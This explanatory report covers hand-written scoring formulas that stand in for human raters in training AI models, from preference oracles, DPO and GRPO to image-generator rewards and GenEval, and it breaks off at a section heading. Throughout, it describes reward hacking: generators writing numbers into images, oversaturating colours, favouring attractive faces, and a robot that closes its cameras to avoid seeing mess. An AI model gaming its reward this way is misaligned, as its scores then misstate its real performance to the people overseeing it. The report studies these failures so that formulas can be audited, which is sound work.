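# Hand-written scoring formulas as substitutes for human preference: the behaviours they reward and how to audit them

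## How a scoring formula takes the place of a human judge

A scoring formula is a fixed, hand-written rule that turns measurements of an output into one number. The output may be a text, an image, a stretch of robot movement or the state in which a software agent leaves a computer. Researchers who train and compare AI models use these formulas in place of people, mostly to decide which of two outputs is better. A formula is easy to run and repeat, but it covers only the quantities its designers chose to measure, so a model trained on the scores may learn to raise its score without producing the quality the designers wanted.

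### From an output to a trained model

Suppose a shop wants a language model to answer customers' emails politely and briefly. Its engineers could pay people to read pairs of replies and pick the better one. Instead they take two measurements of each reply: a classifier's probability that the reply is polite, and the number of words. They write the formula

S = politeness − 0.001 × words.

Reply A has a politeness of 0.90 and 60 words, so it scores 0.84. Reply B has a politeness of 0.94 and 200 words, so it scores 0.74. A small program called a preference oracle compares the two scores and labels A as better. Engineers either collect many such labels or use the scores directly, and a training method then makes replies like A more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, a term that also covers a model or agent that is scored but not trained.

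A measurement can be almost anything a program can return, such as a detector's count of the objects in an image or a judge's yes or no. "Judge" on its own means a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion or which of two outputs is better; this report calls human judges "people" or "raters". Aggregation is the step that combines several measurements or verdicts into one score. The shop's aggregation is a sum, which allows compensation, so a politeness score 0.1 higher makes up for 100 extra words.

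Now take the reply "Thank you so much for your lovely message!" If the classifier gives it 0.99, its eight words bring it to 0.982, well ahead of A and B, and the customer still has no answer. A model that sends this line to everyone is a trivial policy, meaning one that cannot be doing the task. (The shop and its numbers are invented.)

### Why researchers do without people

The obvious reason to replace a human judge with a scoring formula is money, though human labels for a single experiment can be cheap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36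 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. But an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can pay people to score all of it.

Speed matters especially to people who compare algorithms, because every new variant needs a fresh round of labels. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from preferences, rules out real human input for this reason. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework in which language models stand in for human annotators, reports much lower costs and faster iteration.

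Human ratings are also hard to repeat. In a sample of papers cited by the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), only 57% reported how many people took part in their evaluations. Raters also interpret instructions and criteria differently, according to *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022). A formula returns the same score for the same output if its measurements stay the same, but they may vary when one of them comes from a judge.

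Other tasks have a known right answer, so there is no need to ask for an opinion. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set place, such as a box, so that a rule could check it. A compiler checked its answers to programming problems. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it had seen models game them in large-scale training. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists similar rules for vision tasks, which reward the overlap between the box a model draws around an object and the correct box. For code, *SWE-IF* (2025) pairs each instruction about style, documentation or error handling with a deterministic pass-or-fail check.

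The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before *DeepSeek-R1*, called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That is plausible when the rule checks a numerical answer written in a box, but much less plausible when it stands in for a less precisely defined quality, such as good documentation or politeness.

### Truth by stipulation, and proxies

Researchers put scoring formulas to two quite different uses, and the same formula can serve in both.

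In the first case, researchers use the formula to test a learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a programmed reward and hid the reward from the agent. What they called a synthetic oracle then compared clips of the agent's behaviour and picked whichever had earned more reward. The experiment tests whether an algorithm can recover a goal from comparisons alone, and the researchers define the formula as that goal. On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary training on the reward itself. *PrefGen* (Helbling, Rozell and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach with pictures of faces. Its simulated user has a target, such as a certain age and head angle, and prefers whichever of two faces has measured attributes nearer to it. After up to 30 questions, the researchers check how close the system's estimate has come to the target, regardless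 of whether any real user wants such a face.

In the second use, the formula stands in for people and is a proxy, the quantity that training optimises in place of its designers' actual goal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe both situations in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, they labelled pairs with a sentiment classifier, which they called the ground-truth reward. They had no ground truth for summaries and dialogue, so they used GPT-4 as a proxy for human evaluation and ran a human study to justify it. The same sentiment classifier would also become a proxy if it were used in a product whose users want reviews that sound sincere.

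When a formula supplies the preference labels, a good result shows that the algorithm can learn the formula, but not whether the formula is worth learning. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty on large torques from their robot tasks because people watching a video cannot see torques, so the penalised reward would have represented their preferences badly. On a four-legged robot called Ant, training with labels from people clearly beat training with labels from the formula, even when measured by the task's own reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The formula also had a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful.

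In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) challenged the common assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet reached, and the second shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, but the researchers suspect that most people would choose the second. In the data they collected from people in a simple grid world, regret (how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones) predicted choices better than summed reward did.

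Even conclusions about algorithms may not carry over from simulated to human feedback. *AlpacaFarm* found that the best training settings differed between the two. How well a formula agrees with people needs to be measured case by case, and *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* recommends evaluating with people at least once to learn the ground truth and which automatic metrics track it.

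### Deterministic and noisy labels

One way for a preference oracle to turn two scores into a label is a deterministic rule that prefers a if S(a) > S(b). The rule needs a convention for ties. Christiano and colleagues' oracle returned indifference, while the equation in *B-Pref* gives a tie to the second clip. The convention matters more when the formula is a pass-or-fail check, because a large share of pairs may then tie.

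The noisy rule makes the label a matter of chance:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β × (S(a) − S(b))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, from 1952. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how reliably the higher score wins. At β = 0 every label is a coin flip, and as β grows without limit, the rule approaches the deterministic one.

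Rescaling the formula can affect the noisy label but not the deterministic one. The deterministic label depends only on the order of the scores, which any strictly increasing transformation preserves, so it stays the same whether the engineers use S, ten times S or the exponential of S. The noisy label also depends on the size of the gap between scores. Replies A and B are 0.1 apart, so at β = 1 the oracle prefers A with probability 0.525. Multiplying the formula by ten widens the gap to 1 and raises the probability to 0.731, even though the replies are the same.

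A nonlinear transformation of the score changes how much a difference counts at different points on the scale. Many classifiers can return either a probability p or its log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and a programmer may see the choice as a matter of convenience. As probabilities, 0.98 and 0.99 differ by 0.01, as do 0.50 and 0.51, so at β = 1 both pairs give labels of about 0.5025. As log-odds, the first pair gives 0.669 and the second 0.510. Switching to log-odds therefore makes small differences in probability among already excellent outputs count for far more than equal differences in the middle of the range.

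β therefore means little without the scale of the score. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a robotics toolbox, tell users to choose the noise parameter with the range of the underlying score in mind. Anyone who reports noisy labels from a formula should state both.

### The simulated teachers of *B-Pref*

Because real people hesitate, make mistakes and forget, Lee and colleagues thought it unrealistic to test algorithms only against a flawless oracle. They built six simulated teachers that compare two clips of agent behaviour by the total reward in each. Five of the teachers each differ from the ideal in one way. Besides β, the settings are γ, which gives less weight to the earlier steps of a clip, and ε, the probability of a mistake.

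| Teacher | Setting | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal ("Oracle") | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | The higher sum always wins |
| Noisy ("Stoc") | β = 1 | The higher sum wins with the Bradley-Terry probability |
| Short-sighted ("Myopic") | γ = 0.9 | Late steps count for more; a step ten places before the end keeps about 35% of its weight |
| Mistaken ("Mistake") | ε = 0.1 | One label in ten flips |
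| Skipping ("Skip") | Skip threshold above 0 | No label if both sums fall below the threshold |
| Undecided ("Equal") | Equality threshold above 0 | A half-and-half label if the sums are close |

The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested coped fairly well with the skipping and undecided teachers, which even produced better agents than the ideal teacher on a hard walking task. Wrong labels did more damage, and both algorithms often did poorly with the mistaken and noisy teachers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites the *B-Pref* result that flipping only 10% of labels can badly hurt performance, and introduces a filter for corrupted labels, tested against the same mistaken teacher.

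All six teachers in *B-Pref* start from one programmed reward but differ in how the score reaches the learner. Even the short-sighted teacher only reweights the steps, and the programmers' definition of a good step does not change. The benchmark then grades the trained agent by that same reward. If the reward favours the wrong behaviour, an agent can learn that behaviour and still pass with every teacher, and simulating human error will not reveal the problem. *B-Pref* measures robustness to inaccurate reporting of the score, so its results are not evidence that the formula is a good one.

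### How labels and scores train a policy

The oldest of three common methods uses a learned reward model. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a neural network assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry equation turns two clips' total rewards into a predicted probability that one clip wins. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which makes the actual labels as probable as possible under the model. The researchers compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise predicted reward. When the labels come from a formula, the reward model adds a second approximation to the formula's own. In one test, the researchers collected oracle labels only at the start of training, and some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to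 score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. This happened because the network had captured only part of the reward, even though the oracle had labelled every pair correctly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a fixed reference model and a set of labelled pairs, each with a winner w and a loser l, and minimise

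−log σ(c × [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))]).

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an output, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and c is a constant that controls how far the policy may drift from the reference. (The paper writes β for c, which is not the noise setting above.) Each step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The scoring formula affects training only through the label. With deterministic labels, a score difference of 0.001 therefore has the same effect as a difference of 0.9.

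Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can use the scores as they are. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question and scored them all. It then calculated each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Training reinforces answers with a positive advantage and suppresses the rest. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, late 2026) describes methods of this family as the default for reinforcement learning on language models.

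Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the rewards. If a group of two answers has rewards 0 and 1, each reward lies 0.5 from the average and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the rewards are 0.50 and 0.51, both the distance and the standard deviation are 0.005, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. As Gao and colleagues point out, with two samples the advantages keep only the sign of the difference. (Some implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only when the spread is tiny too.) In the shop's formula a gap of 0.01 amounts to ten words, so GRPO would push for a reply ten words shorter as hard as it pushes for a correct proof over a wrong one in another project. Larger groups preserve the relative distances between scores but still lose the overall scale. Multiplying the formula by ten, which moved the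 noisy label from 0.525 to 0.731, therefore doesn't change the advantages.

This division does harm when scores cluster. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) illustrates such clustering with two popular scorers for generated images, CLIPScore and HPS-v2.1, which give nearly the same score to different images from one prompt. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the resulting inflation an "illusory advantage". In their experiments, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated under one scorer and unnaturally dark under another. They attribute this only partly to the division, because smaller advantages would just slow the policy's drift towards whatever the scorer overrates. Both scorers are learned models, so a hand-written formula need not produce dark images, but the division inflates advantages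 in the same way when the formula's scores cluster.

One response is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this improved both quality and diversity when rewards were dense and noisy. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free, such as a correct-or-incorrect check. Even with those rewards, the division gives some questions more weight than others, a "difficulty bias" that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group split seven to one. Its standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples every deviation from the average, compared with doubling them in an evenly split group.

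Wang and colleagues instead have a learned model compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward, reasoning that comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each alone. This would not help if the comparisons were based only on formula scores. An image scoring 0.51 would beat one scoring 0.50 every time, so their win rates would be 1 and 0, and a trivial difference in score would still produce a large difference in reward.

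### Reward hacking, loopholes and exploits

Wang and colleagues' dark images are a case of reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises while performance on the intended goal stays the same or gets worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests watching for a step in training at which the proxy rises and independently assessed performance falls. It also warns that this sign can be missing, because a policy may raise its score without changing quality, or may have shown the bad behaviour from the start. In either case the proxy's training curve looks healthy, so researchers need a held-out measure of quality that they never use as the training reward.

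The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs. Under a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, it ranks the truly worse one higher. Very few practical formulas could fall outside that definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* adds that whether a proxy is hackable does not determine whether training will produce a good or bad policy.

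It therefore helps to distinguish what a formula permits from what somebody has done with it. A loophole is a kind of output that scores high on the formula and low on the intended goal. An exploit is a loophole that a model, an agent or a tester has demonstrably used. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells a well-known example from Amodei and colleagues (2016), in which a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess and so closes its cameras. This is a loophole because it follows from the way the reward is written, whether or not any robot has done it. The shop's thank-you note is another. The endless Pong volleys are an exploit because agents played them, though the reward in that case was learned rather than hand-written.

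## Classifier and detector scores as rewards for image generators

Image generators turn a written prompt into a picture. Researchers who train them without human judges have used rewards such as the size of the image file and the output of classifiers and object detectors.

### File size and a predicted rating

Two papers from 2023 used very simple rewards. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. One of its test rewards was the size of the image's JPEG file. Captions rarely mention file size, so asking for a small file in a prompt doesn't work. The researchers fixed every image at 512 by 512 pixels so that file size depended only on how well the content compressed. They took their prompts from a list of 398 animals.

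When small files earned the reward, the generator (Stable Diffusion 1.4) removed the backgrounds and smoothed what remained. Rewarding large files made it add sharp edges and fine-grained noise, and after enough training, noise replaced the animals entirely. The bare backgrounds hardly count as reward hacking, since Black and colleagues had set small files as the goal and got them. The noise is a better example, because the images should still show the requested animals and the formula has no term for that.

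Another of their rewards, the LAION aesthetics predictor, was closer to something people want. It estimates how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. Its developers fitted it to 176,000 human ratings, using features from CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. The highest-rated images were mostly artwork, and training a generator on the predicted rating changed its animal pictures from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. Switching to drawings raised the predictor's single score but doesn't help someone who wants better wildlife photographs.

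Some prompts asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, described each image, and the formula rewarded descriptions close in meaning to the prompt. The generator began to write the number into the picture. One published example shows eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas". This exploit depends on written words affecting LLaVA's description of what a picture contains. Counting the turtles with an object detector would probably have prevented it.

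Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained the same generator with a method called DRaFT, which calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would change the reward. This only works if the formula is differentiable. In place of file size, they therefore rewarded images that came through JPEG compression with little damage:

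R(x) = −‖x − d(c(x))‖²

Here c compresses the image x and d decompresses it, so the reward is highest when the decompressed image is identical to the original. The trained generator again produced plain, single-colour backgrounds. Reversing the sign of the reward produced heavy texture and, in one case, an octopus with more than eight arms. Two training methods and two different formulas thus led to much the same pictures, which suggests that they result from rewarding compressibility rather than from either algorithm.

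On the LAION predictor, DRaFT reached high scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly disabling large parts of the predictor during training, but the collapse still happened with 95% of it disabled. A bonus for differences between images brought back some variety, at the expense of the aesthetic score. In another experiment they trained on one model of human preferences and used a second as a held-out measure. What worked best there was to scale down the weight changes after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to its original state. Stopping early and penalising drift during training were both less effective. (They also found that the aesthetic results in the original DDPO paper came from a faulty implementation of the reward, so the program behind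 a formula needs checking as well as the formula.)

In one experiment in the same paper, the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat, while the prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. In another, the prompt was "a bowl of fruit" and the reward was the sum of an object detector's scores for the strawberries it found. The bowls contained more and more strawberries as training went on. Clark and colleagues wanted strawberries, but a sum of this kind has no upper limit on their number.

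### Four rewards for one generator

Generators have improved greatly since 2023, but the problem remains. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a newer generator, Janus-Pro, with four rewards and tracked each run on eight measures. The first reward was HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The second was the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt. The third was a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with the detector.

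| Reward | How the images changed | What happened on other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score (HPS) | Striking colours and vivid backgrounds, often oversaturated and unrealistic | Aesthetic score rose; object and prompt-match scores fell |
| Object detector | Simpler scenes with the object in the centre, less variety | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell |
| Fine-tuned judge | Much the same as with the detector | Much the same as with the detector |
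| Preference score and detector | Still oversaturated and unrealistic | Steadier, moderate gains |

The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but the curves for HPS stop at 1,200 because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards. Scores from three broader scorers, which Hong and colleagues never used as rewards, didn't rise consistently under any of the four. Wang and colleagues found the same oversaturation with a related preference scorer. Adding the detector didn't remove it, because the combined training still favoured gains in HPS.

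With every reward, the images contained what the researchers call structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head. None of the rewards measured whether objects were physically plausible, so they did not penalise these errors.

How much damage the training did overall depends on the measure and the size of the model. Hong and colleagues also tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. For the smaller Janus-Pro, with one billion parameters, training on any of the four rewards raised all three ratings above those of the untrained model. Even HPS raised realism, from 0.355 to 0.452. With seven billion parameters, HPS raised the aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to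 0.416. The case for reward hacking is therefore clearest in the larger model. In the smaller one, training on an imperfect reward seems to have improved the images in several ways while also introducing unwanted behaviours.

### Can the rewards recognise a broken image?

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out why artifacts went unpenalized. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, but people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A useful reward should give the clean image the higher score. The accuracy figures below count a tie as half a correct answer.

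| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
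| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The existing scorers range from 39% to 68%, where chance is 50%. Scorers with similar accuracy can have quite different faults. HPS never ties, and with 202 pairs its 53% is hard to distinguish from guessing, so its scores are mostly noise on this question. The detector, at 58%, gives both images the same score in 143 pairs. In the other 59, it scores the clean image higher 46 times, or 78%, which is nearly as good as ArtifactReward. It ties so often because it can still recognise a flawed object, such as a tent-shaped tennis racket. The aesthetic score and MANIQA are worse than either because they favour the flawed image more often than not, so training on them could select for artifacts.

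ArtifactReward is the researchers' own remedy. They ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and take the probability of "no" as a share of the two answers:

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the image scores 0.75. An automatic procedure used about 200 labelled examples to rewrite the question several times so that it would separate clean from flawed images as well as possible. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the 202 test pairs overlapped with those examples, so the 80% figure may be too high.

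The results of training with ArtifactReward are better evidence. Adding it to HPS raised realism on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576 in the smaller model and from 0.475 to 0.661 in the larger one. The aesthetic rating fell in both, as expected if it had come partly from garish colours. But these ratings come from GPT-4o, not people. A generator could also learn to exploit ArtifactReward's own mistakes, and three epochs of training may be too few to reveal them.

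### Attractive faces

HPS and similar scorers learn from people's choices between images, and those choices reflect more than image quality. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces that were supposedly all AI-generated. Half of the faces were real photographs. Among these, participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. They did so even when asked to judge image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

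To test whether scorers have the same bias, Mannering and colleagues made images that differed in one attribute at a time. They took 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled for 40 attributes, including "young", "pointy nose" and "attractive". They altered each attribute separately with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that encodes an image in an editable form and then rebuilds it. Each face received four edits per attribute, each increasing or reducing the attribute by a random amount, which produced 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score.

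"Attractive" had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes in four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. In ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30, possibly because the people who supplied that model's training data had instructions about fidelity and matching the prompt rather than personal taste. More detailed captions, written by a language model for each image, generally weakened the correlation and removed it for ImageReward.

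The researchers used CLIP and the LAION aesthetics predictor as controls, and "attractive" was not among the top five attributes for either. They describe both as models without human preference data, which is slightly inaccurate for the LAION predictor. Its developers fitted it to human ratings, although these were ratings of single images rather than choices between two.

These correlations could also arise because the autoencoder produces cleaner images when it makes a face more attractive. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the one preference model whose training data included real photographs. The bias was smaller but still present, with scores correlating at 0.35 with human labels of attractiveness in each of two datasets.

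It also affects what generators produce. When the researchers fine-tuned two generators on preference scores, the faces became younger, more often female and, according to a separate classifier, more attractive. In another experiment, they used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and searched for starting noise that would raise the HPSv2.1 score. For one generator, PixArt-α, the average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and the predicted attractiveness of its faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward agreement with the prompt, yet its score rose as the pictures moved towards the opposite of what the prompt asked for. This is as clear an exploit as the misspelt turtles, although the search did not change the generator's weights.

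For a repair, Mannering and colleagues adjust the score S using the predicted attractiveness A:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ to make the adjusted score carry as little information about attractiveness as possible without moving it far from the original. On 9,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction seems sensible for comparing existing images, but a generator trained on the adjusted score could in theory exploit it. Because the correction subtracts points for attractiveness, the generator could gain by making faces that the classifier wrongly rates as unattractive and HPSv3 still scores highly.

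### GenEval, a rule over detections

Most of the scores discussed so far come directly from a learned model. GenEval, a widely used benchmark with 553 prompts, applies a hand-written rule to a learned model's output. An object detector lists the objects it finds in an image, and a program checks the list against the prompt. The prompts cover six skills: single objects, two objects, counting, colours, position ("a dog right of a tie") and attribute binding, which means giving each of two objects its own colour.

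*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares two versions of GenEval's rule for passing an image. Under the official rule, an image passes if the detector finds at least the requested number of each object and the most confident detections have the right colours and positions. Only counting prompts also set a maximum. The strict rule requires exactly the requested number for every prompt. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 adaptation of GRPO to image generators, gives its maximum reward only to images that satisfy the strict rule.

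The official rule accepts a picture of five dogs for the prompt "a photo of a dog", so training on it would not discourage a generator from drawing extra dogs. This loophole did not affect Flow-GRPO, which trained on the strict version. The strawberry example from Clark and colleagues suggests what might happen with the official rule.

Zhang and Liu scored the same images under both rules. They used 32 images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before and after training with Flow-GRPO, and none of the prompts was in the training set.

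| Skill | Before, strict | Before, official | After, strict | After, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

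The strict and official rules give different scores only when an image contains surplus objects, which the official rule allows. Training with the strict reward reduced the share of such images from 13% to under 3%. The reported gain is 0.40 under the strict rule and 0.30 under the official one, so anyone quoting a GenEval score should say which rule they used.

### How much of the gain is real

Zhang and Liu give good reasons to think that much of the rise in detector score from 0.64 to 0.94 is real improvement, although a rise this large could suggest that the generator has learned to exploit the detector. They base their case on how many attempts the original model would have needed to match the higher score.

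For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, the original model could already produce at least one correct image in 32 attempts for 347 of the 353 prompts. Training mainly made the first attempt more reliable, and one image from the trained model matched the best of between four and ten from the original. Excluding position prompts, generating eight images with the original model and letting the detector pick the best one would have given about 90% of the gain without any training.

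The results for position are different. The original model got 16% of its images right and solved 69% of the prompts when given 32 attempts at each, or 89% when given 128. The trained model was right 94% of the time on the first attempt. It was also right 93% of the time on the 31 position prompts that the original model never solved in 32 attempts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The original model's failures were not simply due to missing objects, because when it did draw both, it arranged them correctly in only 5% of cases, compared with 98% after training. It is difficult to see what trick could produce this result, since putting the cup to the left of the umbrella is the task itself.

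Zhang and Liu acknowledge that the evidence is limited because the same detector provided the training reward and judged all the results, and no people checked the images. Training also made images from the same prompt about a third less varied, a drawback that GenEval does not measure. The drop was nearly as large among correct images alone. On position prompts, the trained model tended to repeat one layout, with the two objects apart on a plain background.

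Flow-GRPO normally includes a penalty, known as the KL term, for drifting away from the original model. A second version trained without this penalty shows the limits of the score much more clearly. Every image took on the same pale background, and images from one prompt became almost identical. This version did clearly worse than the original model on ten prompts, compared with only one for the version trained with the penalty. Yet their overall GenEval scores hardly differ: 0.92 without the penalty and 0.91 with it under the strict rule, and 0.94 for both under the official one. GenEval scores alone therefore give no reason to prefer the model trained with the penalty.

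In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, a model that can both read and generate images, to inspect its own picture, write down what is wrong and revise it up to three times. The reward came from a detector and also gave credit for each round that improved the image. The GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.84. Scores also rose on three benchmarks not used in training, including WISE, which went from 0.63 to 0.74. Reinforcement learning on the image generator alone, without the revisions, raised GenEval from 0.71 to 0.76 but left WISE at 0.54, compared with 0.55 for the original model. Both methods raised GenEval, the score they had trained for, but only the held-out benchmarks showed that the improvement from training with revisions was much broader.

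### Partial credit

Under GRPO, a pass-or-fail reward teaches the generator nothing when every image in a group fails. Flow-GRPO therefore gives partial credit and takes the average over the parts of the prompt, which lets one part make up for another, as weighted lists of questions about an image also do. For each kind of object the credit is

1 − |c − ĉ| / c,

where c is the number the prompt asks for and ĉ is the number the detector finds. Three cups instead of four earn 0.75. Three dogs instead of one earn −1, so surplus objects can cost more than missing ones. Colour earns the fraction of the requested objects that have the right colour.

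The score for position is either 0 or 1, with no partial credit. However, if both objects are present in the wrong arrangement, the released program records an additional 1 alongside the 0 for the relation. The image's reward is then the average of 1, 1, 0 and 1, which is 0.75, instead of the 0.67 it would get without the additional 1. A generator could therefore get three quarters of the reward by producing both objects, even if the words "left of" had no effect on where it placed them.

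That loophole didn't matter much in practice. Zhang and Liu found that 24% of the original model's position images scored at exactly this level, compared with only 1.6% of the trained model's. Full marks were still worth more, and the trained model earned them for 94% of its images. Partial credit also provided some signal to learn from on prompts the original model never solved, as its designers presumably hoped. Of the 47 such prompts across all skills, 45 produced images with at least two different rewards.

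But the signal may concern the wrong part of the task. In a group where no image has the cup to the left of the umbrella, partial credit can teach the generator to draw one cup and one umbrella, but not where to put them. Zhang and Liu think the model learned placement from other position prompts on which it sometimes succeeded, and carried it over. Their own smaller training runs fit this account, because prompts that the original model had never solved became solvable sooner when both objects had appeared in training.

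### When the detector is wrong

A rule over detections can also reject images that most people would accept. The original model draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which is reasonable because real bears are not purple. The detector has separate classes for bears and teddy bears and labels the toy "teddy bear", so the image fails every time. When Zhang and Liu scored the same images against the teddy bear class, all of them passed. "A black kite and a green bear" also fails, because the model draws the bird of prey called a black kite.

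These errors distort training. The standard Flow-GRPO model kept drawing the toy and failed all 32 attempts at this prompt, while the version without the drift penalty drew a purple animal and succeeded on all 32. The same pattern appeared with "a brown orange", where the image changed from an orange fruit to a dried slice. That change is arguably an improvement, since the prompt asked for brown. The bear's score went from zero to perfect because the generator began drawing the kind of bear the detector recognises, which is no improvement for a person who was happy with the toy.

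Such mistakes also account for a larger share of the lost points as generators improve. Three of the 94 colour prompts fail every time because the model converges on a reading that the detector rejects, lowering the score by about 3 points out of 100. Before training, the strict colour score was 29 points short of perfect, so these prompts were a small part of the shortfall. After training, it was 11 points short, and they account for more than a quarter of that. This is one way evaluator drift can arise, where a fixed scorer agrees less and less with people as the images it scores change. A detector that was good enough to rank weak generators may be too crude to rank strong ones.

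Reinforcement learning can cause the same change within a single training run, because it shifts the model towards images the detector accepts. An agreement rate measured on the original model's images may therefore not hold for the trained model's. People should label a fresh sample after training, and it should include images that failed, since the purple bears would never appear in a sample of images that passed.

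## Formulas that reward steady progress

GenEval scores one image at a time, but other tasks call for a series in which some quality rises step by step, such as five portraits of a person growing older or a robot run that gets steadily closer to finishing a job. A formula for such a task has to turn a list of measurements into one number, and several ways of doing this sound alike but reward quite different things.

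### Four ways to score a rise

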